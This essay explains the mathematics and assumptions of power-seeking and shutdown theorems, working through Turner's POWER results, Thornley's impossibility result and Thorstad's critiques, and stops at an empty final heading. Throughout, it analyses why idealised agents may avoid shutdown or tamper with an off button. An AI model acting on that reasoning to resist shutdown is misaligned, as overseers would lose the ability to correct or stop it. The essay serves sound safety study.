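# Power-seeking and shutdown theorems: what they prove and what they say about trained AI systems

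## What do these theorems assume about agents, and what can a theorem establish?

Power-seeking theorems and shutdown theorems are mathematical results about idealised decision-makers. AI safety researchers have been proving them since the mid-2010s to make precise an older worry that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. The power-seeking theorems compare choices across many possible goals. Their best-known conclusion is that for most goals it is optimal to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. The shutdown theorems show that an agent that can interfere with its own off button will often do so if its preferences meet a few conditions. Both kinds of theorem appear in arguments that advanced AI could escape human control. Whether they support those arguments depends on what they assume and how closely a real AI system resembles the agent in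 the proof.

### The informal argument

Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". The standard example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro reasoned that an unplugged robot plays no more chess. Any action that lets people unplug it therefore scores very low by the robot's own standard, so it will act to stop them. The argument assumes only that the robot has a goal and that being off prevents it from achieving that goal. It does not require the robot to fear death.

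The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental value is something worth having for the sake of something else, as money usually is. According to the thesis, some instrumental values make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. Bostrom added that the survival of one particular machine may matter little to software that can copy itself. Bostrom also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, whereas most people have good instrumental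 reasons to file a tax return without feeling any urge to do so.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that certain means would raise agents' chances of achieving their goals from the claim that agents will in fact pursue those means. A proof of the first claim does not establish the second. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter too.

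In the mid-2010s the two camps were still arguing mostly from opposed intuitions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, listed sceptics who held that intelligence tends towards ethical behaviour, or that resources are so plentiful that a powerful machine would leave people alone. To give the debate a firmer basis, they modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that gathers and spends resources in each. In this model the agent trades only while trade gets it more than force would. It leaves a region alone only if its goals give weight to what happens there, and perhaps not even then. They admitted that the mathematics was easy, and concluded that Omohundro and Bostrom had been right, "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality", a qualification that also applies to every later theorem.

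### States, actions and rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the most influential of the later results. It uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. An MDP consists of states, actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the present state. A reward function assigns a number to each state.

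A simplified version of the graph that Turner and colleagues use shows how the formal setup works. A robot begins in a state called Start, from which it can move to Off or to Door. Off is a terminal state, meaning that every action taken there leads back to it, so it can represent shutdown. From Door the robot can move to North or South, and in either room it can stay or move to the other. Let the reward be 2 in Off, 3 in North and 0 everywhere else.

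A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. This robot has two options in each of four states and no real choice in Off, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 policies. To compare them, add up the rewards that each one collects, multiplying every reward by a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A robot that goes straight to Off collects 2 at every step from the first onwards:

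2γ + 2γ² + 2γ³ + … = 2γ/(1 − γ)

A robot that goes through Door to North and stays there collects nothing at the first step and 3 at every step after it:

3γ² + 3γ³ + 3γ⁴ + … = 3γ²/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.5, shutting down earns a total of 2 and avoiding shutdown earns 1.5, so shutting down is optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 18 and 24.3, and the optimal policy avoids shutdown. The optimal choice changes at γ = 2/3, so with these rewards it depends only on the discount rate. If the rewards are swapped, so that Off gives 3 and North gives 2, going to Off is optimal at every discount rate between 0 and 1.

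The reward in Off is a number for ranking outcomes. The calculation keeps counting it forever, even though the robot enjoys nothing after someone cuts the power. An optimal policy is defined only as the best of the sixteen. The definition doesn't cover how a system might find that policy or how a system that fell slightly short would behave.

### Preferences without a reward function

Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) starts with an agent that is already trained. It keeps the states and actions but replaces the reward function with preferences over trajectories, which are full sequences of states and actions. An agent is seldom certain where an action will lead, so each action corresponds to a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. If the robot believes that the door jams one time in ten, heading for Door is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of trajectories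 that continue through it and a 0.1 chance of trajectories that do not. These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

Thornley takes one relation as basic, weak preference (roughly, liking one option at least as much as another), and defines the rest from it:

- An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X.
- It is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other.
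- It has a preferential gap between X and Y if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

These assumptions do not require an agent to have an inner life. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines preferences purely in terms of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

In a single choice, indifference and a preferential gap can look the same, but slightly improving one option tells them apart. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone who is indifferent between pistachio and mint will choose mint with chocolate chips over pistachio, provided the chips are any improvement. Someone with a preferential gap may choose either pistachio or mint, and may still choose either when the mint has chips, yet always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No numerical scale can represent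 the second person's preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as both plain mint and mint with chips, while those two would need different scores.

The shutdown theorems rely heavily on two conditions on preferences, transitivity and completeness. Transitivity requires that an agent which weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z. Omohundro's example of a violation is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, so that it has no preferential gaps. The ice-cream eater with the gap shows that an agent's preferences can be transitive without being complete.

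The reward-maximising robot cannot have a gap in its preferences, because each of its policies has a numerical total, and of any two totals one is at least as large as the other. Completeness is therefore built into the framework of Turner and colleagues, where it is easy to overlook. Thornley lists it as a separate condition that a designer can inspect and perhaps reject.

### What a proof licenses

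A theorem establishes that its conclusion holds if its premises do. A correct proof puts that conditional beyond dispute, so critics of these results mostly argue about whether the premises are true of the systems people worry about. But a failed premise does not refute the conclusion. For example, there might be a proof that every optimal policy in some environment avoids Off, and a deployed system whose policy is not optimal. That system might still resist being switched off, either because it is close enough to optimal to behave the same way or for a reason unrelated to the proof. The theorem gives no ground for expecting resistance, but showing that the system is safe requires separate evidence.

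The theorems also reach different kinds of conclusions. Turner and colleagues prove a tendency. In environments with a certain symmetry, at least as many reward functions favour keeping options open as favour the alternative, when the functions are counted in a particular way. A tendency allows exceptions, so the robot with a reward of 3 in Off is not a counterexample. We can't tell from the theorem whether a given robot is an exception.

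Thornley's first theorem is an impossibility result. Roughly, no agent can satisfy six conditions on how it forms and acts on its preferences, prefer one state of its shutdown button to the other, and still leave the button alone when it can interfere. This is useful to designers because it implies that an agent that does leave its button alone must lack at least one of these properties. Thornley says that nobody should be more confident that an agent will not tamper with its button than that it violates at least one of the conditions. Strictly, the conditions must include caring about the button's state, since an indifferent agent can meet the other six and have no reason to interfere.

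An agent must violate a condition to be safe here, but that may well not be enough. For example, an agent with circular preferences violates transitivity but could still tamper with the button. For each condition, Thornley therefore asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent open to shutdown. In 2024 Thornley found no condition for which both answers were a clear yes, but by 2025 was proposing to give up completeness.

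The tendency result is much less useful to a designer. Its contrapositive implies only that if most reward functions in an environment do not favour keeping options open, the environment lacks the required symmetry. This describes environments and gives no direct guidance on what sort of agent to build.

### Bridging assumptions

Predicting a trained system's behavior from a theorem of either kind requires a bridging assumption, which is a premise that the proof does not supply. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes this the main objection to using the theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk, because the people who rely on the theorems have yet to state these assumptions precisely and defend them. Four bridging assumptions are in dispute.

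The most obvious assumption is optimality. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents, though they acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to such policies, but the theorem does not prove this.

The theorem is about most reward functions, and concluding from it that a real system will probably seek power requires a further assumption about how real systems get their goals. "Most" in the theorem gives equal weight to every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some of these reward functions than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones.

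The gap between what a theorem proves and what is true of real systems is easier to miss with completeness, because Thornley's second and third theorems include completeness as an explicit condition. Assuming it in a theorem is uncontroversial, but people dispute the further claim that a competent trained system will meet it. Omohundro's picture of self-improving machines that remove every exploitable flaw in their own preferences suggests that it might. Thornley argues that developers can train agents to have preferential gaps and that the agents can keep them.

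The last assumption is that the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button. If two trajectories differ only in whether the agent tried to interfere with the button, it does not care which one it gets. It may still care a great deal about whether someone presses the button. Thorstad objects that an agent that gives any weight to human wishes will not be indifferent to tampering once a person has asked it to shut down. Thornley accepts that training might produce an aversion to tampering, but doubts that anyone could currently confirm that the aversion would cover methods nobody had trained against, or that it would hold when the agent had much to gain by staying on.

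## What does the theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power prove?

The "power-seeking theorem" is a group of results that Turner and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2021. Two propositions hold at every discount rate but require an environment with an exact symmetry. A theorem and its corollary apply to many more environments and cover shutdown, but only for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. All of these results rely on swapping rewards between states to turn a reward function that counts against the conclusion into one that counts in favour.

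### Listing an agent's options

To compare options without fixing a goal, Turner and colleagues start from an MDP with no reward function and describe each policy by the states it passes through. A policy's visit distribution is a list with one entry per state. The entry is the discounted number of times the agent visits that state:

f(γ) = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁, s₂, ... are the states in the order the agent reaches them, and e(s) is a list with 1 for state s and 0 for all the others. If moves have uncertain results, f averages over the possible paths. The policy's value is the sum of each entry of f times that state's reward. F(s) is the set of all visit distributions that policies can produce from state s, so it covers everything the agent can do from there.

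The paper's running example is a larger version of the robot graph with Start, Off, Door, North and South. Start now has a third exit, to a state we can call Hall, and from Hall the robot can go to Den or Stairs. In Den it can stay or go to Stairs, but from Stairs it can only go to Den. The rest of the graph is unchanged, and the robot can never return to Start.

An option's discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. From Off, the robot has one option, which is to stay (10 visits to Off). From Den, it has two. It can stay (10 visits to Den) or alternate between Den and Stairs (5.26 to Den and 4.74 to Stairs). From South, it has three. It can stay (10 visits to South), alternate between South and North (5.26 to South and 4.74 to North), or move to North and remain there (1 to South and 9 to North).

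Alternating between South and North is a dominated option, meaning that no reward function makes it the single best one. Staying in whichever room gives more reward always does at least as well. But the robot cannot stay on Stairs, so if only Stairs gives reward, alternating between Den and Stairs is the best it can do.

### How POWER scores a state

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a single reward function R, the optimal value V*(s, γ) measures that ability, since it is the discounted total that the best policy collects from s. For a range of goals they average over a distribution D of reward functions, after two corrections:

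POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E means the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. Without the subtraction, a state could look powerful just because its own reward was high. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1, while the total usually grows without limit. For example, if every state gives a reward of 5, POWER is 5 in every state and at every discount rate.

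Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In Off the robot has no choice, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. From South it can settle in the better of two rooms from the next step on, and the larger of two such draws averages 2/3. Den falls in between. If Den pays more than Stairs, the robot stays where it is. If Stairs pays more, the robot alternates and gets the better reward only every other step. Averaging the two cases gives

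POWER(Den, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which is about 0.588 at γ = 0.9. As γ falls towards 0 the figure rises to 2/3, because a very impatient robot cares only about the next step, and for one step it can have whichever of the two it likes.

Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. When γ is close to 1, a robot therefore gains almost no POWER by crossing a room, and large changes in POWER come from moves that it cannot quickly undo.

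In a simple deterministic world, an older measure called information-theoretic empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent could bring about n steps from now. The choice of n is arbitrary, and Turner and colleagues draw a small graph in which the score changes each time n switches between odd and even. POWER uses the agent's discount rate instead of a fixed horizon.

POWER still depends on D. If every reward function in D gives reward only in Off, then Off has the most POWER. South therefore can't have more POWER than Off for every distribution, which is why the theorems are stated for "most" distributions.

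### Counting reward functions

In a simple example, a robot is one step away from three end states, Off, A and B, and stays forever in whichever one it enters. Their rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The reward in the starting state is the same whichever way the robot goes, so only these three rewards affect its choice.

| Reward in Off | Reward in A | Reward in B | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
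| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

Shutdown is best in 2 of the 6 assignments. With n end states and n different rewards, Off gets the highest reward in (n − 1)! of the n! assignments, which is 1/n of them.

A permutation rearranges rewards among the states, and the orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can make from it. Similarly, the orbit of a distribution D is the set of distributions made by applying the same permutation to every reward function in D. If D draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, as in the uniform example, every permutation leaves D unchanged, so D is the only member of its orbit.

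Definition 6.5 of the paper then fixes the meaning of "most". Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two states. The relation f₁ ≥most f₂ holds when, for every distribution D in the class under discussion,

(number of members of D's orbit with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂)

Ties count for neither side, and an even split satisfies the definition, so at least half of every orbit has f₁ at least as large as f₂. This is weaker than what "most" suggests in ordinary English. Thorstad describes the relation in words as "at least as many" but writes a strict inequality between the two counts in the formula. If every state has the same reward, the orbit has one member, which is a tie, so the count is 0 to 0. Under the strict inequality, this reward function would be a counterexample to the theorems.

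In some cases, Turner and colleagues also prove that the reverse relation does not hold, so the favoured side has a strict majority in the orbit of at least one distribution.

The requirement applies to each orbit separately, so it needs no assumption about which orbits are likely. Whether a count within an orbit is evidence about probability is a separate dispute.

### The swapping argument

F(s) "contains a copy" of F(s′) if swapping some states in pairs, and leaving the rest alone, turns every option in F(s′) into an option in F(s). For example, exchanging Den with South, and Stairs with North, turns Den's two options into two of South's three, so F(South) contains a copy of F(Den).

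By Proposition 6.6, if F(s) contains a copy of the undominated options in F(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

If s also has an undominated option left over, the reverse relation fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. South has one left over, moving to North and staying there. So South has at least as much POWER as Den for most distributions, and the reverse does not hold.

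The proof is easiest to follow with a reward function that goes against the claim. Suppose the rewards are 3 at Den, 0 at Stairs, 1 at South and 2 at North, with γ = 0.9. Under this function alone, POWER is 3 at Den and 2 at South, so Den has more. The swap changes the rewards to 3 at South, 0 at North, 1 at Den and 2 at Stairs. South now has more POWER, with 3 against about 1.53 at Den, where the agent can do no better than alternate between rewards of 1 and 2.

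The same thing happens every time. Write R for any reward function that favours Den and φR for its swapped version. Then

POWER of South under φR ≥ POWER of Den under R > POWER of South under R ≥ POWER of Den under φR

The first step holds because whatever the robot could do from Den under R, it can do from South under φR for the same reward. The middle step is the assumption that R favours Den. The last step holds because anything the robot can do from Den under φR is a relabelled version of something it could do from South under R. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each one that favours Den is paired with its own reward function that favours South.

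There can also be reward functions that favor South and have no match on the other side. Suppose Den and South both give a reward of 1, and Stairs and North both give 2. The swap leaves this function unchanged, and the function favors South because the robot can stay in North but not on Stairs.

Each of these comparisons covers only two states. Under most distributions, Off has no more POWER than Den, and under most, Den has no more than South, but these need not be the same distributions. So the full ranking of all three states may not hold under most distributions, as Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote.

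### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.6 ranks states, while Proposition 6.9 ranks actions. It uses the optimality probability P(s, a, γ), which is the chance that a reward function drawn from D has at least one optimal policy that takes action a in state s. Suppose the options that begin with action a contain a copy of the options that begin with a′. Two conclusions then follow, each under its own condition and each at every discount rate:

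- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then for most distributions a leads to at least as much POWER on average as a′.
- If the only way from s to the states beyond a and a′ is to take one of those two actions in s (or an action with the same effect), then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

As before, the reverse cannot hold if a's side has an undominated option left over. Both conditions hold for Door and Hall at Start, because swapping the two entrances, and the rooms behind them as before, gives everything beyond Hall a counterpart beyond Door. So going to Door is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going to Hall, however patient the robot is.

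The same proposition cannot be used to rank Off last. A robot that chooses Off spends every later step in a single state. A robot that chooses Door has to spend one step in Door first, so none of its options is the copy of the Off option that the proposition requires. Suppose Hall and the rooms behind it are removed, and the five remaining states get the rewards −100, −100, 0, 3 and 4 in some order. With γ = 0.5, going to Off is optimal in 32 of the 60 possible assignments, because a robot that discounts the future this heavily will not go through a very bad Door to reach a good room. In Thorstad's restatement, shutdown comes last at every discount rate in the paper's graph, but that would require the copy condition to hold, and it doesn't.

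Turner and colleagues also apply Proposition 6.9 to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it, and conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately. An early reader objected that most reward functions either ignore the vase or favour breaking it, and that swapping "broken" with "intact" pairs each reward function that favours one with a function that favours the other. Turner answered that the claim concerned only the next move. Leaving the vase intact keeps more options open, because the robot can still break it later but cannot mend it once broken. The robot may well tend to break the vase eventually.

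### Shutdown and average reward

To get a result about shutdown, Turner and colleagues let γ go to 1. Rewards that the agent collects only in passing then stop mattering, including whatever the robot gets in Door, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward in the long run. What counts is the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state, which the paper calls a recurrent state distribution (RSD):

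d = limit of (1 − γ) f(γ) as γ approaches 1

From Start, the robot can reach six of these. It can spend all its time in Off, Den, North or South, or split its time equally between Den and Stairs or between North and South.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run outcomes, A and B, that the agent can reach from s. Suppose A contains a copy of B, and no state that features in A or B also features in any other undominated outcome. Then

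P(A, average) ≥most P(B, average)

where P(A, average) is the chance that some policy with the highest possible average reward ends up in A. Patient agents therefore tend to end up in the larger set of outcomes. Proposition 6.12 is the matching result for POWER: at γ = 1, a state whose long-run outcomes include a copy of another's has at least as much POWER for most distributions.

Corollary 6.14 is the part that bears on shutdown. Let x be a state in which the agent can settle for good, and suppose it could settle in at least one other state, y. Then

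P(every outcome except x, average) ≥most P(x, average)

and if there is a third such state, the reverse fails. The proof needs only one swap. If settling in x is strictly better than everything else, exchange the rewards of x and y, and settling in y now beats settling in x.

The corollary concerns where an agent ends up, so the agent may still pass through x on the way. For example, a robot that could stay in the middle of a room forever will tend not to, but it may often cross the middle. Shutdown is a special case because Off is a terminal state, so an agent that enters it also ends up there. An agent that maximises average reward therefore tends never to enter Off.

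Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. They keep the rules of movement, discard the game's score, and treat death as a terminal "game over" state that displays the final position of everything on the screen. In their example, going left kills the player, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. The corollary implies that policies with the highest average reward tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions considered look nothing like the game's score.

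The corollary guarantees only that Off is best in at most half of the assignments. With three end states, that allows up to 3 of the 6, although the true figure is 2. Turner and colleagues left open whether an environment with a million suitable swaps produces a stronger tendency than one with a single swap. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) showed that it does. In the graph with Hall and Door, their result raises the guaranteed share of each orbit for which avoiding Off is best on average from a half to three-quarters. This fits the 1/n rule, since Off is one of four states where the robot can settle permanently. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

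### More POWER does not mean optimal more often

Optimal policies can be more likely to head for a state with less POWER, even though POWER measures how well an agent can do from a state. The result is therefore not circular. Turner and colleagues show this in an appendix, with an example in which an agent can go north (N) or north-east (NE) and rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, N leads to a POWER of 3/4 and NE to a POWER of 2/3, but NE is optimal with probability 2/3 and N with probability 1/3.

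A simple layout produces these numbers. Suppose N leads to a place where the agent can either stop for good or carry on to a junction, which leads to two more stopping places. NE leads directly to that junction. An agent that goes N can have the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, while one that goes NE can have the best of two, which averages 2/3. But N is the right choice only if the first stopping place is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the agent reaches the best place sooner by going NE. The extra option therefore raises the average reward the agent can get, even though in most cases the agent has no use for it.

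The uniform distribution is the only member of its orbit, so this single case also refutes the general claim that actions which tend to lead to more POWER tend to be optimal. Turner and colleagues therefore had to prove their results about POWER and about optimality separately. POWER and optimality agree when the agent chooses between two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other.

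### Which environments have the right symmetry

Much of the early argument about the paper was over how many environments contain such forks. One critic, who debated successive drafts with Turner online, complained that readers had to work through about twenty definitions to find out where the theorems applied. He also gave several cases where they did not apply.

One proposed counterexample was a car on a one-way street with five parking places in a row. The car can stay or drive on but never reverse, and the last place stands for shutdown. Staying in the first place keeps the most options open. But if each place has a different reward and the driver is patient, staying there for good is best in only 1/5 of the ways to assign the rewards. In the other 4/5, the optimal policy drives on and gives up an option. Turner replied that waiting and driving on are not a fork, because a car that waits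 can still drive on later. The result about where agents end up does apply, and it holds here, since the car stops before the last place in 4/5 of the assignments. I think the objection and the reply were both right, and the example shows that the theorem does not imply that optimal agents keep their options open at every step.

Reversible moves cause a related problem. If Door opened both ways, a robot that went through it could come back and take Hall instead, so the outcomes beyond Hall could also be reached through Door. The two sets of outcomes would overlap, and Theorem 6.13 could no longer compare the two exits. The shutdown corollary avoids this problem because the robot can't return from Off, so shutting down and staying on never lead to the same outcome. This is why Turner concentrated on survival.

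Loops can also prevent a match. An agent that cycles through three states forever spends a third of its time in each, and a swap can copy that outcome only onto another three-state loop. If one branch has such a loop that is best for some reward function, and the other branch has none, the theorem cannot show that optimal policies tend to choose the other branch, however many outcomes that branch offers.

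Randomness is the most serious difficulty. The definitions allow for it, but a copy has to match every probability exactly. Suppose one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random. A player who stays alive for now can no longer be certain of settling in any particular final screen, so there is no second state to swap, as the corollary requires. Dying at once may still be a poor choice under nearly every reward function, but the corollary does not prove it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to meet, and they hope for later results that need only approximate similarity.

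Turner agreed that the paper should explain more plainly when the theorems apply, but defended them by reporting that they could be used on almost every new environment Turner thought of, setting aside known problems such as partial observability. This is some evidence that the class of environments the theorems cover is worth studying, but it does not show how much of the real world belongs to that class.

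The symmetry also depends on how the modeller draws the states. If every state includes a complete log of the agent's actions, and the log keeps running after shutdown, then off becomes many states, because each action the disabled robot "chooses" adds a new log entry. The graph then branches equally everywhere, and with independent, identically distributed rewards every state has the same POWER. Turner accepted that the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears if rewards can depend arbitrarily on the log, but considered such a log artificial, since a real camera would stop recording any choices once the robot was destroyed. Turner added that the goals people give to agents have much more structure than arbitrary preferences over sequences of actions. The point about goals is reasonable, but it relies on a view about which reward functions are likely, and the theorems contain no such premise.

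Even where the symmetry holds, the results apply only to exactly optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are partially observable. They conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. They write in their conclusion that the results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

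## Does "most reward functions" mean "probably"?

The theorems count reward functions, so concluding that a real system will probably avoid shutdown also requires an assumption about how likely each function is. Turner and colleagues write that a person with no prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking in environments with the right symmetry. But they recognise that their count weighs every member of an orbit equally, while designers aim for good reward functions. They respond to this problem in only one sentence, which suggests that the harmless members of an orbit may be hard to specify.

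### From a count to a probability

In the earlier example, the three end states (Off, A and B) have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and Off is best in two of the six assignments. Suppose a designer wants the robot to choose Off and writes one of those two reward functions nine times out of ten. The theorem still holds, since four of the six reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, but the robot avoids it with probability 0.1.

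The inference doesn't require equal weights. The proof pairs each reward function that favours Off with a partner that favours another state. If every partner is at least as likely as the function it is paired with, then avoiding Off is at least as likely as entering it. The designer in the example breaks this condition. If the two functions that favour Off are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.45, while the other four share the remaining 0.1.

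The count and the probability agree if a person believes that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Swapping states leaves that belief unchanged, so it is the only member of its orbit and the theorem applies to it directly. Someone who knows nothing that distinguishes one state from another should therefore think that a patient, optimal agent is at least as likely to avoid shutdown as to accept it.

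For anyone better informed, the theorem implies only that at least half of the rearrangements of their beliefs would support this conclusion. An earlier abstract of the paper made the stronger claim that "for most prior beliefs" one should expect optimal policies to seek power. This again gives every rearrangement equal weight, but of beliefs rather than rewards. If I have good reason to believe that the designers gave Off the highest reward, it doesn't matter that I could have been equally confident about some other state.

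### What counts as one state

Treating all states alike still requires deciding what counts as a state. Suppose the modeller splits Off into k states that differ only in the time at which a clock stopped, and the robot can choose among them. If all the rewards are different, one of the off states is best in k/(k + 2) of the assignments. That is a third when k is 1, a half when k is 2, and four-fifths when k is 8. Adding a log of past actions to the state, as a critic proposed, has the same effect on a larger scale.

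Turner replied to this kind of objection in *MDPs are not subjective*, a post first called *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. The post considers a small graph in which one state might really be a million states that look alike to us. If so, optimal policies would tend to go there, and the theorems would depend on an arbitrary choice by the modeller. Turner once accepted this conclusion but later rejected it, arguing that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the model. For example, if a program calculates Pac-Man's reward from the positions on the screen, two situations with the same positions must get the same reward, even if other things inside the computer differ.

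This is a good answer for an existing system that someone can inspect. It helps less in forecasting what future systems will do, because the forecaster has to guess how they will work. The critic also argued that a sufficiently detailed environment contains the log without anyone adding it. If the state includes the position of every atom, and the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the past can usually be worked out from the present.

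Turner had another reply, which I find more convincing. Suppose we start with independent, identically distributed rewards over the original states and then add the log to each state. If our beliefs about the agent's goals have not changed, two states that differ only in the log must have the same reward. Optimal policies then avoid shutdown exactly as often as before. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears only if we believe that the agent may care about the log for its own sake. So the disagreement over how to describe the states is about which goals are likely.

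The critic suggested giving more weight to reward functions with short descriptions. Similarly, the page *instrumental convergence* informally defines a strategy as convergent if it is best for most "compactly describable goals". Counting permutations gives very different weights. Suppose there are a million states, and the reward is 1 in the half of them where a certain light is on and 0 in the rest. One sentence describes this reward function, but a typical member of its orbit follows no rule, so describing it takes a list of about a million ones and zeros.

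### Rewards built from features

Turner later agreed that it is unrealistic to treat every permutation as a reward function that someone might specify. Designers reward things they can observe, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored. Turner therefore reworked the results for rewards of the form

R(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

where each x is a feature of the state and each w is the weight that the designer gives it. The orbit now consists of all the ways to rearrange the weights.

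In Turner's example, an agent can go left, where there are two end states, or right, where there are three. The original theorems guarantee only that at least half of each orbit favours going right. Now suppose each shape has a weight, and the reward depends on the weight of the shape the agent is standing on. The agent can reach only a triangle on the left, but a circle or a star on the right. Going right is then best in at least two-thirds of the ways to assign the three weights to the shapes.

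Other features weaken or reverse the tendency. If the only features are being alive and being dead, half of the possible orders of their weights favour death, even if the raw states favour survival by a thousand to one. Turner also describes a grid with mirror-image sides, where going left leads to negative coordinates and going right leads to positive ones. If the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates and both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and swapping the weights doesn't change this because both are still negative.

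Turner applied the same reasoning to a game like StarCraft, where an agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, Turner expects training to produce an agent that gathers that resource and therefore stays in the game. If every weight is negative, the agent should learn to throw its resources away, and after that, losing would not change its reward. Turner did not train agents to test these predictions.

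The general requirement is that if a plausible reward function favours the smaller set of outcomes, the swapped version used in the proof must be plausible too. Turner thinks that real methods of specifying objectives are flexible enough to meet this requirement in the situations that matter. This is more reasonable than assuming that all permutations are equally likely, but it is still an assumption linking the theorem to practice. The coordinate example shows that it can fail even in a very simple environment.

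### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the counting argument against its usual conclusion. In the example, a large network of states called Dreamland replaces Off in the robot graph with Off, Hall and Door. Once inside Dreamland, the robot can move between any two of its states but can never leave. Each Dreamland state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the robot could do beyond Hall or beyond Door. Proposition 6.9 then implies that going to Dreamland is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going to either room, at every discount rate. Dreamland has an entrance to match Door, so it fits the proposition better than the single Off state does.

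We can make the proportions as lopsided as we like by adding end states. In the example with three end states, we could keep A and B and replace Off with 98 dream states. If the robot can stay in any of these 100 states and each has a different reward, a patient robot does best in Dreamland in 98% of the ways to assign those rewards to the states.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could easily avoid the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland, and the agents would go there to count sheep. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would realise that the dream states are all much the same and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer. But if a thousand ways of counting sheep deserve no more weight than one shutdown state, then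 the number of states on each side is not good evidence about what the agent would do.

The first option is a problem only for someone who treats the count of reward functions as a prediction. Anyone else has no reason to expect a given agent to enter Dreamland, and so no reason to think the fix would work. The fix also has a practical problem, because a real computer needs electricity to count sheep, and an agent that wanted to keep counting would have a reason to protect its power supply.

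The second option is better for a defender of the theorems, who can use Turner's work on features to explain it. The dream states share nearly all the features that a reward function is likely to depend on, whereas the states an agent can reach by staying in the world differ in many of them. This may well be true of real environments, but it is a claim about what agents are likely to value, and a defense that relies on it no longer depends much on the number of states.

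### Permuting an agent's values

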